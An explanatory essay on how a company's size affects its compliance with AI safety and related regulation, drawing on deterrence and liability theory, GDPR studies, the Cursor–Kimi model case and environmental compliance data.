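# How firm size shapes compliance with AI safety rules

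## Who has to comply, and why might a company's size matter?

AI safety rules are duties on the companies that build or sell artificial intelligence. A company may have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, document how it trained the model, report serious incidents to a regulator, or protect the model from theft. Some of these duties come from legislation, such as the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Others come from voluntary pledges or contracts between companies. These companies range from laboratories with billions in revenue to start-ups of five people, and a start-up's founder may spend months on paperwork that a laboratory can assign to one of its lawyers for a week.

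Economists have studied the link between firm size and regulation for decades, in industries from banking to pharmaceuticals. AI rules are too new to have produced comparable evidence, so the reasons to expect size to matter among AI developers come mostly from theory and those older industries.

### Four kinds of developer

A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains models at or near the highest level of capability. A smaller model maker also trains its own general-purpose models, but with far less money or computation. General-purpose models can do many tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further or modifies it in another way, then uses or releases the result. A product start-up is a young company that builds a product on someone else's model.

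These labels describe what a company does with a model, and one company can carry several of them, as the history of Kimi K2.5 shows. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained this general-purpose model and released its weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone who has them run or alter the model. Cursor, a start-up, sold a tool for writing software. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both, which left it little freedom over prices. In March 2026 Cursor released its own coding model, Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5.

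The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor adapted Kimi for use in its own product. Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, on a large body of data made up mostly of code. Most of the computation went to training on passages of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This was followed by a shorter phase with passages of up to 256,000 tokens, then a brief round of training on selected coding tasks. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming jobs and training strengthens whatever led to success.

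In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi through another company, Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, under an authorised commercial partnership. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, had bought it. Moon (2026) reported the price as $60 billion in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Within five months, the same team had been a product start-up, a fine-tuner and part of a much larger developer.

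### Four measures of size

Lawmakers and licensors have measured size in at least four ways: by staff, revenue, training computation and number of users. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that the AI Act allows a microenterprise with fewer than 10 employees and less than €2 million in turnover to run a simplified version of the quality management system required for high-risk AI. For general-purpose models, the Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations), a threshold that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy. Private rules can use other measures. The Kimi K2.5 licence, as quoted by a user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, requires a company to prominently display the Kimi name if its product has more than 100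 million monthly users or if it earns more than $20 million a month.

Different measures of a company's size often give conflicting results. Headcount and computation diverge most easily, because a company can rent ten times as many chips without hiring ten times as many people. Suppose a laboratory with 150 employees rents 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. The laboratory's headcount places it within the EU's class of small and medium-sized enterprises, or SMEs, which have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, but it has used enough computation that the law treats its model as a possible danger to society at large. Headcount is also a poor guide to spending in this industry. *Safety Research and the Allocation of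 Frontier Compute* (2026) cites work by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman, of the research group Epoch AI, titled "Compute Accounts for the Majority of Expenses of AI Companies".

Even a model with many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can take relatively little computation to train. Composer 2.5, a later Cursor model on the same Kimi base, has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active at a time, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model of that design would have to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

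A company that fine-tunes a model may use more computation than the company that built it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation on this model as Moonshot had. (In The Decoder's account, he spoke of a quarter of the pretraining, which is a narrower claim.) On Cursor's own coding test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, two leading models at the time. A "small developer" may therefore be small in staff, income, computation or reach, and a finding about one of these may not apply to the others.

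### Complying, and seeming to

A company complies formally when it produces the documents a rule requires, and substantively when it achieves the rule's purpose. A developer that copies a risk assessment from a template and files it on time has complied formally. A developer that tests its model, finds that it gives dangerous advice and fixes the problem has complied substantively, even if it files late.

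A firm that doesn't want to comply with a rule can avoid it, by lawfully arranging its affairs so that the rule doesn't apply, or evade it, by breaking the rule when it does apply. Under Kimi's licence, a company that deliberately held a product's revenue at $19 million a month would be avoiding the duty to display the name. A company that earned $25 million a month, had no other agreement with Moonshot and concealed where its model came from would be evading that duty. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is avoiding a rule, evading it or doing neither. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi only after users spotted references to the model and pressed the company. But Moonshot then congratulated Cursor on an authorised partnership, and a private agreement can replace a licence's standard terms.

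### The weight of a fixed cost

The simplest reason size matters is that many duties cost about the same for any company. Suppose every developer must commission a yearly outside safety assessment that costs €200,000. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in €2 million a year, but 0.01% for one that takes in €2 billion. If compliance costs a fixed amount *F* plus a fraction *v* of revenue *R*, its share of revenue is *v* + *F*/*R*, and *F*/*R* approaches zero as revenue grows.

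Few duties cost the same however large a company gets. If the law requires one assessment per model and the large company sells fifty models, it pays €10 million, or 0.5% of revenue. That share is a twentieth of the small company's, whereas it would be a thousandth if the large company sold only one model.

A heavy burden does not by itself lead a company to break the rule, though. Complying costs each company €200,000, and an owner who thought only of money would compare that same sum with what breaking the rule might cost. But the small company may not have the cash or be able to borrow it. Or it may drop the product, in which case the rule has removed a developer without causing a violation.

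### When breaking a rule pays

The economist's account of deterrence fits in a line. A firm complies when

*c* < *p* × *f*,

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the authorities detect a violation, and *f* the penalty. With a 5% chance of detection, a €200,000 duty needs a penalty above €4 million. The condition leaves out conscience, habit and the opinion of customers, all of which keep firms honest when the sum comes out the other way. It is useful mainly for showing where size enters.

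A company's size matters first because it affects the penalty. Lawmakers often scale fines to revenue to avoid crushing small firms, but when compliance has a fixed cost, this can leave those firms without a financial reason to comply. Suppose the maximum fine is 5% of revenue and the required assessment costs €200,000. A company with €2 billion in revenue faces a fine of up to €100 million, so complying is worthwhile if the chance of detection is just over 0.2%. A company with €2 million in revenue faces a fine of at most €100,000, so complying would cost more than the fine even if detection were certain.

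A flat fine does not solve this problem, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. If the small company owns €1 million, it can lose only €1 million, whether the fine is €4 million or €40 million. The condition becomes *c* < *p* × min(*f*, *A*), where *A* is the firm's assets, so the chance of detection now has to exceed 20%.

A violator can escape a penalty either because no one holds it to account or because it cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call these the disappearing defendant problem and the judgment-proof problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, and criticize earlier writers for conflating their effects on incentives. The distinction matters for remedies because a regulator who catches few violators can compensate with higher fines only if the firms can pay them. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and posts the weights under a false name presents both problems.

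### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The same cap applies to damages after an accident, which can be far larger than any fine. Shavell (1986) gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He observed that an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. In his model, a party chooses a level of care *x*, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But a party whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*, so if it is indifferent to risk, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.

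How much a party's assets affect its care depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any harm it causes, Shavell proved that parties with very low assets take no care and that, above some point, care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, where the injurer pays only if it took less than due care, parties with very low assets also take no care, but parties start taking due care once their assets reach a level still below the possible loss.

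Suppose the €200,000 safety assessment reduces the yearly chance of a €100 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents €1 million of expected harm, so society should want every developer to buy it. Under strict liability, the assessment reduces a developer's expected liability by 1% of its assets, which exceeds the €200,000 price only if the developer owns more than €20 million. Under negligence, the assessment removes the developer's liability, saving it 2% of its assets, so the threshold falls to €10 million. A start-up with €3 million in assets would not buy the assessment under either rule.

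Shavell treated care as effort that does not use up the injurer's money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that when care does cost money, the ranking reverses and strict liability produces more care than negligence. Most of what AI developers do for safety costs money, so Shavell's preference for negligence may not apply to them. Both papers accept that there is a cap on what a poor firm can lose.

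Low assets also affect whether a company enters a business. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose no more than its assets, it may want to build the plant even if society would be better off without it. An underfunded developer deciding whether to release a powerful model is in a similar position.

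Shavell reviewed the remedies and found a drawback in nearly every one. Compulsory liability insurance makes firms pay for expected harm through their premiums, but if insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, the insured firm has less reason to be careful than before. Minimum asset requirements shut out firms that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. Shavell (2005) repeated both warnings in a later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Lawmakers can extend liability to a richer party with some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. Criminal penalties can deter people who have too few assets for liability to deter them, but at a high social cost. Direct safety regulation avoids the problem if firms must take the required steps before they may operate and the regulator knows which steps to require. A safety rule backed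 only by fines after the event has the same limit as damages, because a firm cannot pay more than it has.

Large firms can be judgment-proof too, because what matters is a firm's assets relative to the harm it could cause. Shavell noted that a drug with bad side effects could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise. For AI, opinions differ depending on the harm considered. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and puts more weight on competitive pressure and on the psychological biases of young, venture-backed companies. That seems right for ordinary lawsuits, but a catastrophe on the scale that many frontier safety rules are meant to prevent would exceed any company's assets, so even the largest laboratory is judgment-proof against that risk.

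### Knowledge, visibility and the troubles of large firms

The deterrence condition applies only if a firm knows the rule exists, and many small firms have no one whose job is to find out. Learning what a law requires and building a system to meet it are one-time costs that come early, when a company has the least to spend. This pushes small developers towards non-compliance. Fines do little to fix this kind of non-compliance because a firm cannot weigh a penalty it has never heard of, so plain guidance should help more.

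Public visibility, by contrast, mostly pushes large companies to comply. Regulators, journalists and customers watch a well-known company, and it has a reputation to lose, while a small one may escape notice. There are exceptions in both directions. A small site can be quicker to inspect, and members of the public sometimes inspect software themselves. Users, for example, noticed Kimi's name in Composer 2's technical traces.

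Large firms also face difficulties that small ones don't. A company with dozens of products in many countries has more rules to follow and more places to break them, and a safety policy that its head office adopts may never reach the team that ships the model. This complexity weakens substantive compliance but leaves formal compliance intact, because head office produces the documents.

Of these forces, political influence is the hardest to classify as raising or lowering compliance. A large firm can lobby for an exemption or for a rule that suits its existing practice, or it can threaten litigation until a regulator settles for less. If it gets a rule that suits its practice, its compliance record will look excellent, and anyone who compared only violations would miss that the firm had partly written the rule.

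### What American firms spend on compliance

These forces work in opposite directions, so theory alone cannot show which firms carry the heaviest burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) is the broadest attempt to measure that burden, covering American firms in nearly all industries from 2002 to 2014. The researchers had no accounts showing what each firm spent on compliance, so they inferred it from the jobs that firms paid people to do.

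They began with O\*NET, a government database of 19,636 short statements describing the tasks of every occupation. They searched the statements for "regulation", "regulations" and "regulatory", then for 34 looser terms such as "statute", "permit" and "compliance", and read the matches to remove false ones, such as "codes" in the sense of computer programs. That left 829 tasks. An earlier version by Trebbi and Zhang (2023), under the same title, explains how the tasks were weighted. A task with one of the first three words scored 1, and a task with only a looser term scored 0.75. The researchers then reduced the score if the task also covered other subjects. For example, a statement about keeping up with medicine, equipment, data processing, government regulations, health insurance and financing counted as one-sixth regulatory.

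The researchers average over an occupation's tasks, giving important tasks more weight, to get the share of working time the occupation spends on regulation. Compliance officers have the highest share, at 34.3%. The researchers then weight each occupation's share by its portion of a firm's payroll, using data from a federal survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, and call the resulting percentage RegIndex. A firm that pays $100,000 to a compliance officer and $900,000 to people whose jobs involve no regulation would score 3.43%.

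The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the strictest definition and 3.33% by a broad one that includes taxes. The share of wages spent on compliance rose with employment up to about 500 staff, then fell. Firms with around 500 staff spent a share 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest. Trebbi and Zhang report the same two figures in their journal article of the same title in the *Review of Financial Studies*.

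The pattern holds within industries and states. It also holds among firms that operate in a single state, so the burden of following several states' laws cannot fully explain it. In 14 million job advertisements, medium-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did when hiring for the same occupation. The pattern is weaker in manufacturing and utilities than in finance and retail. Industry also matters a good deal. NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* (2023) reports that compliance averaged 3.9% of labour spending in transit and ground transport, which is much further from the norm than any difference linked to firm size.

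The curve rises before it falls, whereas fixed costs alone would make it fall from the start. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the fall to economies of scale. Large firms concentrate compliance work in specialists, whose share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 staff and firms with 5,000. The researchers considered two explanations for the rise. Lawmakers may exempt small firms from many rules, or inspectors may leave small firms alone, so those firms do less to comply. To separate these explanations, they looked at which tasks expanded when agencies issued new requirements and which expanded when agencies hired more enforcement staff. The index rises by 0.57 percentage points between the smallest firms and those with about 500 staff, and tasks that expanded with new requirements account for 0.55 points of that rise. Exemptions, rather than lax enforcement, therefore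 seem to explain almost all of the rise. The classification is rough, because more than a third of the tasks responded to neither influence clearly enough to classify, and the researchers split those evenly between the two groups.

### Why cost is not compliance

A firm may have a low RegIndex because it is exempt, because it complies efficiently, or because it ignores the law. The researchers' model allows for the last possibility. In the model, a firm employs √(*p* × *r* / *w*) compliance workers, where *p* is the chance of inspection, *r* the strictness of the requirements and *w* the wage of compliance staff. Halving the chance of inspection therefore reduces compliance staff by about 29%, even if the law doesn't change. A high RegIndex doesn't prove that a firm behaves well either, because the index measures hours of work on regulation, and those hours may go into formal compliance that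 protects nobody.

The measure also has several gaps that probably make small firms look less burdened than they are. It leaves out work that firms buy from outside lawyers and accountants. Industry surveys put spending on outside advisers at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a ten-person firm with no in-house lawyer presumably spends a larger share than average. The measure does not separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules. Because it is based on wages, it also misses the unpaid time that owners spend filling in forms. It excludes buildings and abandoned projects too. Adding equipment raises the estimated cost by about a fifth, and the inverted U remains. The study does not measure the benefits of regulation, and Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang (2024) acknowledge in *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation* that research on benefits lags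 well behind research on costs.

The study's mechanisms are a useful guide for AI developers, but its numbers do not transfer to them. The data end in 2014, before any law on general-purpose models, and the peak at 500 staff reflects where American lawmakers happened to set their exemptions. A share of wages is also a poor measure for a laboratory that spends most of its money on computation. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can require a few engineers and many chips, and an index based on payrolls would leave out the cost of the chips.

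## How did small and large firms respond to data-protection law?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Like the AI Act, it covers most industries, applies to companies abroad that serve people in the EU, and carries fines tied to worldwide revenue. It has also been in force long enough for economists to have measured its effects.

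Data-protection law applies to a bakery with a mailing list as well as to Google. A firm that handles personal data needs a legal ground for doing so, such as consent or a contract. It must keep the data secure, explain in plain language how it uses them, correct or delete them on request, and report serious leaks. It must also write an impact assessment for riskier uses, and some firms must appoint a data protection officer.

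As passed, the law makes one narrow exception for smaller organisations. Those with fewer than 250 staff need not keep a written record of how they use data, unless the use is more than occasional, involves sensitive data such as health records, or could put people's rights at risk. Almost any firm with a payroll uses data more than occasionally, so few could rely on the exemption. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to organisations with fewer than 750 staff.

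### What the law cost

The most quoted figures on compliance costs come from surveys. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) cites a report by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, that 20% of companies, and 34% of those with at least 1,000 staff, had spent over $1 million on outside advice and technology. These surveys rely on firms' own estimates, and some of the organisations behind them sell help with compliance. They also miss very small firms, since a company of ten people could hardly have spent $1.7 million.

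Demirer and colleagues (revised February 2026) used a large cloud-computing provider's records instead of self-reports. The records show how much data each customer stored and how much computation it bought each month from 2015 to 2021. The researchers compared firms that used data centres only in Europe with similar firms in the same industry that used them only in the United States, about 37,000 firms in all. Storage and computation had followed similar trends in the two groups before the law took effect. Two years after it took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computation.

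To estimate the cost implied by that response, the researchers model the GDPR as a tax on data. If a provider charges *p* for a gigabyte, the firm's full cost is (1 + λ)*p*, where λ*p* covers securing the data, answering the required requests and the risk of a fine. The tax should lead firms to use less data relative to computation. Price changes before 2018 showed that firms find this hard, since they raised their ratio of computation to data by only 3% or 4% when data became 10% more expensive relative to computation.

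Because firms change their mix of data and computation so little when prices change, even a small shift in the mix points to a large hidden cost. If firms use 4% more computation per gigabyte when data becomes 10% more expensive, a firm that uses 10% more is behaving as if the price of data had risen by 27%. The researchers allowed for each firm's earlier mix, changes in cloud prices and the trend among American firms in its industry, then attributed the rest of the shift to the GDPR.

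On this measure, the law raised the cost of data by 22.4% on average. When the researchers ranked the firms in each industry by number of employees, the increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth, then 27%, 23%, 19% and about 14% for the largest.

In the American payroll data, by contrast, Trebbi and colleagues found that the burden rose with firm size up to about 500 staff, mostly because small firms were exempt from some rules. The GDPR has hardly any such exemptions, and its burden falls with size even among the smallest firms. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that economies of scale favour larger firms across the whole size range unless lawmakers protect small ones.

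The cost of data rose steeply, but data is a small part of most firms' budgets, so their total costs rose little. Data made up 23% of what the firms spent on data and computation together, so the combined cost rose by only 3.9%. Since information technology is a small part of most firms' spending, Demirer and colleagues estimate that total production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. The software figure is this low even though it reflects a 28.1% rise in the cost of data, about the same as the smallest fifth of firms faced. The gap between small and large firms is therefore proportionally wide but amounts to a modest sum of money, at least for the everyday use of data.

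The estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary or a lawyer's first review, and these should weigh most on small firms. It also leaves out multinationals, along with start-ups too young to have been steady cloud customers two years before enforcement began. The researchers infer the cost from firms' behaviour, so fear of a fine raises the estimate and ignorance of the law lowers it, to zero for a firm that ignored the GDPR completely.

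### Profits, products and suppliers

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) uses company accounts, which capture fixed costs, from 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries outside the EU. It compares industries that sell a large share of their output to European consumers with industries that sell little. Across all the firms, it found no significant effect on profits or sales. Profits fell by 2.1% at the technology firms most exposed to Europe, but sales held steady, which suggests higher costs rather than lost customers. Non-recurring expenses and wage bills rose, but operating expenses did not. The effect on profits was no longer detectable from 2019, which is consistent with the law's heaviest costs coming at the start.

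Whether small firms suffered more depends on how size is measured. The effect on profits was about two percentage points worse for small firms than for large ones when size was measured by number of employees. Only small firms had a significant fall in profits when it was measured by total assets, and there was no difference when it was measured by sales. "Small" here means below the national average in a database that leans towards large, old and productive companies, so the result may not apply to a five-person start-up. Frey and Presidente urge caution about this result and do not insist that their main estimates are causal.

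The estimates have also changed a good deal between versions. The working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) reported that exposed firms lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales, and that small technology companies lost almost twice the average share of profits. For the published version, Frey and Presidente excluded EU firms from the main sample, counted only sales to consumers and adjusted for swings in European demand. The average effect then disappeared, so the 8% figure has been superseded.

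Some firms respond to a rule by withdrawing their product. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. The number of available apps reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a third within a year, and new app launches fell by 47%.

They explain the loss of existing apps and the fall in new ones differently. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and removes it if the earnings won't cover the cost of complying, so most of the apps that disappear have few users. The developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn, so higher costs also prevent some apps that would have succeeded. Consistent with this, the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

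Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google, rather than the GDPR, probably removed most of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, which forced out apps that nobody was updating. It was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out neglected apps, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, much as it had before.

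This objection badly weakens the claim about apps that left. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps roughly halved on Apple's store, which Google's purge didn't affect. But that number began falling on both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as the researchers argue, or something else may have been slowing the app business.

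Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Administrative burden was a problem for 85%, and 36% lacked knowledge of the law's details. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates the number driven out. It also relies on developers' own accounts of their motives, and some may have blamed the law when the real problem was a weak product.

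Small suppliers can lose business even if they comply, because their customers may switch to larger, better-known suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, on more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among the remaining ones rose 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Frey and Presidente cite two other studies with broadly similar findings. Most of the change that Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising.

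In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) reviews this literature and concludes that it has mostly, though not always, found harm to firms, along with some objective gains in privacy. He warns that a suitable comparison group is hard to find. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, so an American "control" firm may have changed its behaviour too. He also lists uneven compliance as an obstacle, since a law's measured effect depends on how much of it firms obeyed.

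### Who complied

*Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) points out that nobody has compiled overall figures on how many firms comply with the GDPR. The same researchers have produced the most useful evidence by firm size, which concerns the duty to explain to people what a firm does with their data. Under this duty, a privacy policy must disclose a list of specific items and must do so in clear and plain language.

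A regulator can check in minutes whether a privacy policy discloses everything on a required list, but two officials may disagree about whether its language is plain. Ganglmair and colleagues (2024) model this as a game in which the firm chooses whether to meet the disclosure requirement or the plain-language requirement, and the regulator chooses which to inspect. If the regulator can inspect only one, it tends to pick the one where it is more likely to catch a violation. The firm expects this and puts its effort into disclosure.

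To test the idea, the researchers collected 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms had posted between 2014 and 2021. About 62% of the firms had fewer than ten staff and only 2% had more than 250, so this is one of the few studies here that covers very small firms well. After the law took effect, the policies contained almost 80% more of the required information. (That is how the researchers read a regression in logarithms; the exact conversion gives a rise of about 118%.)

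For plain language they used a standard readability score adapted to German:

score = 180 − (average words per sentence) − 58.5 × (average syllables per word).

A higher readability score means an easier text, and a score below 50 counts as difficult. The average policy scored about 36 before the law and roughly 4% less after it. The result depends on the measure, as another score, which best matched people's judgements of sample passages, improved by 0.4%. In the 2026 study, which uses the same policies, readability got worse on 22 of 33 measures and better on seven.

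Gambato and colleagues also asked how many policies would pass if Germany adopted the readability standards that some American states set for insurance contracts. Fewer than 30% would meet the German equivalent of the Texan standard, and only a few per cent would meet the stricter one used in Michigan and Massachusetts. Formal compliance had improved a great deal, but the rule's purpose, that people should understand what they are told, was no closer to being met. The requirements to be complete and to be readable also conflict, since a policy that has to cover more is harder to keep simple.

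Larger firms did slightly better on both disclosure and readability. Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that the readability score fell by about 4.1% at a firm with ten staff and 3.4% at a firm with 1,000. Relative to their starting lengths, the larger firm's disclosures ended up about 10% longer than the smaller firm's. These gaps are tiny compared with the difference between how firms did on disclosure and how they did on readability. Whether a regulator could easily check a requirement mattered far more than firm size.

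The researchers suggest that large firms took more care because they expected regulators to watch them more closely. They acknowledge that large firms may also find drafting cheaper or have more to disclose, but having more to disclose would not explain better readability. Readability also fell less among firms in industries dominated by a few companies, which fits the idea of closer scrutiny. None of these differences in readability appears on the measure that best matched human judgement.

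Germany also allows a comparison of regulators with different budgets, because each of its 16 states has its own authority for private firms and all of them enforce the same law. In 2018 their budgets ranged from less than €0.25 to more than €1.50 per resident. Readability fell less where the authority had more money, but the estimate is only weakly significant and again depends on the measure. Better funding had no detectable effect on disclosure, where firms were already responding strongly.

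A privacy policy is evidence only of formal compliance, because a firm of any size can publish a good one without changing how it handles data. The cloud records are more direct evidence of what firms do, and they show European firms keeping less data. But a firm that keeps less data may still mishandle what it has.

### Who was punished

The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore €20 million for any company with revenue below €500 million. A fine that large would put most small firms out of business, but authorities rarely fine them close to that amount.

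Demirer and colleagues examined 1,730 published fines, totalling over €3 billion, from a database kept by the law firm CMS. A quarter of them were for less than €2,000 and fell on small businesses. A restaurant was fined €75 and a jewellery manufacturer €2,600, while Amazon was fined €746 million and Meta €1.2 billion.

| | Number of fines | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Fines under €2,000, on small businesses | about 430 | at most €0.9 million |
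| The Amazon and Meta fines | 2 | about €1.95 billion |
| All published fines | 1,730 | over €3 billion |

Small businesses appear often in the list of offenders but account for almost none of the total amount fined. Their smallest 430 or so fines add up to less than 0.03% of that total. The list does not show whether a small firm that breaks the law is more or less likely to be fined than a large one, because nobody knows how many firms of each size broke the law. It is also incomplete, since authorities do not publish every fine.

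Even so, the average firm's risk of a fine is very low. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, so there has been about one published fine for every 11,600 of them. If every firm ran the same risk, the expected cost of even the maximum €20 million fine would be only €1,730. If firms complied only when the expected fine exceeded the cost of compliance, they would meet hardly any costly duty. Yet firms cut their data by a quarter and rewrote their privacy policies. Some were presumably responding to customers, the threat of lawsuits or conscience, and some may have greatly overestimated the chance of a fine.

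The risk of enforcement varies by firm. Authorities act partly on complaints, and Ganglmair and colleagues expect more complaints about larger firms. They report that Bavaria's authority alone received 6,185 complaints in 2020. But a large company can also influence which authority takes the lead by choosing where to put its European headquarters. Gambato and colleagues note that critics have accused Ireland's authority of lacking commitment in cases against Meta and TikTok, which both have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

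### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an AI developer based in New York, is the best-known small company to receive very large fines under the GDPR. It copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a facial-recognition service that it sells mainly to police forces. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed the regulator's order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total nearly €96 million.

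Britain's regulator fined the company a further £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it found that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that finding in October 2025 and sent the case back.

Clearview says it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, arguing that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. At that point, Clearview was not publicly known to have paid any of the EU fines.

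The company might have struggled to pay in any case. When Americans sued it for collecting images of their faces, it could not fund a large cash settlement. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a deal that instead gave them a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. That values the whole company at about $225 million, and the EU fines would equal nearly half of that.

Clearview is beyond the authorities' reach and has limited assets, two problems that Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish. Distance probably explains more of its failure to pay than size does, because a German start-up with the same finances would have offices, bank accounts and managers that a German court could reach. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, which would put their own money at risk as well as the company's.

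## How did small and large firms respond to environmental and product-safety rules?

European regulators fined Clearview AI, but the company had no office in the EU where they could enforce the fines. Rules are easier to enforce against a paper mill or a slaughterhouse, because it operates in the country that regulates it and inspectors can visit to measure its emissions or test its meat for contamination. American agencies have inspected such plants for decades, and their records show how much firms of different sizes spent on compliance, whether they followed the rules and, in some cases, how much harm remained.

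Most of these records describe plants rather than firms. A plant is a single site, and a large company may own many small ones.

### Large plants spend more on pollution control

Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, combined American surveys of pollution-control costs with census records of each plant's staff and output, which gave them 321,526 yearly records between 1974 and 2005. For each record, they divided the cost of running pollution controls (including wages, materials, energy and wear on equipment) by the value of the goods the plant shipped. They then compared plants in the same industry, state and year.

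Plants with at least 1,000 workers spent $1.91 to $5.49 more per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50. The gap narrowed to $1.34 to $4.41 once the researchers accounted for a plant's age and whether its owner had other plants. Plants owned by larger firms also spent more than similar standalone plants.

The range is wide because 22% of the records show no spending. The share was 51% among plants with fewer than 50 workers and 5% among those with 1,000 or more. The lower estimate treats every zero as accurate, as it would be for a workshop that produces no pollution. The higher one assumes that plants reporting zero had costs that the survey missed. Becker and colleagues think the true figure is between the two.

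Because so many plants reported spending nothing, averages can mislead. Average spending is the share of plants that spend anything multiplied by the average amount those plants spend. Suppose half of small plants spend $10 per $1,000 of output and the rest spend nothing, while 95% of large plants spend $8 and the rest spend nothing. Small plants then average $5 and large ones $7.60, even though the small plants that control their pollution spend more per dollar of output than the large ones that do. There are signs of this in the real data. Among plants that reported some spending, spending per dollar of output fell as plants got larger in one of the researchers' two preferred calculations, and fell and then rose in the other.

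Becker and colleagues note that small plants may spend less because the law may exempt them or set weaker requirements for them, and because regulators may seldom visit them. Equipment with a high fixed cost would have the opposite effect. Since spending rose with size overall, they conclude that exemptions, light enforcement or both outweighed the economies of scale.

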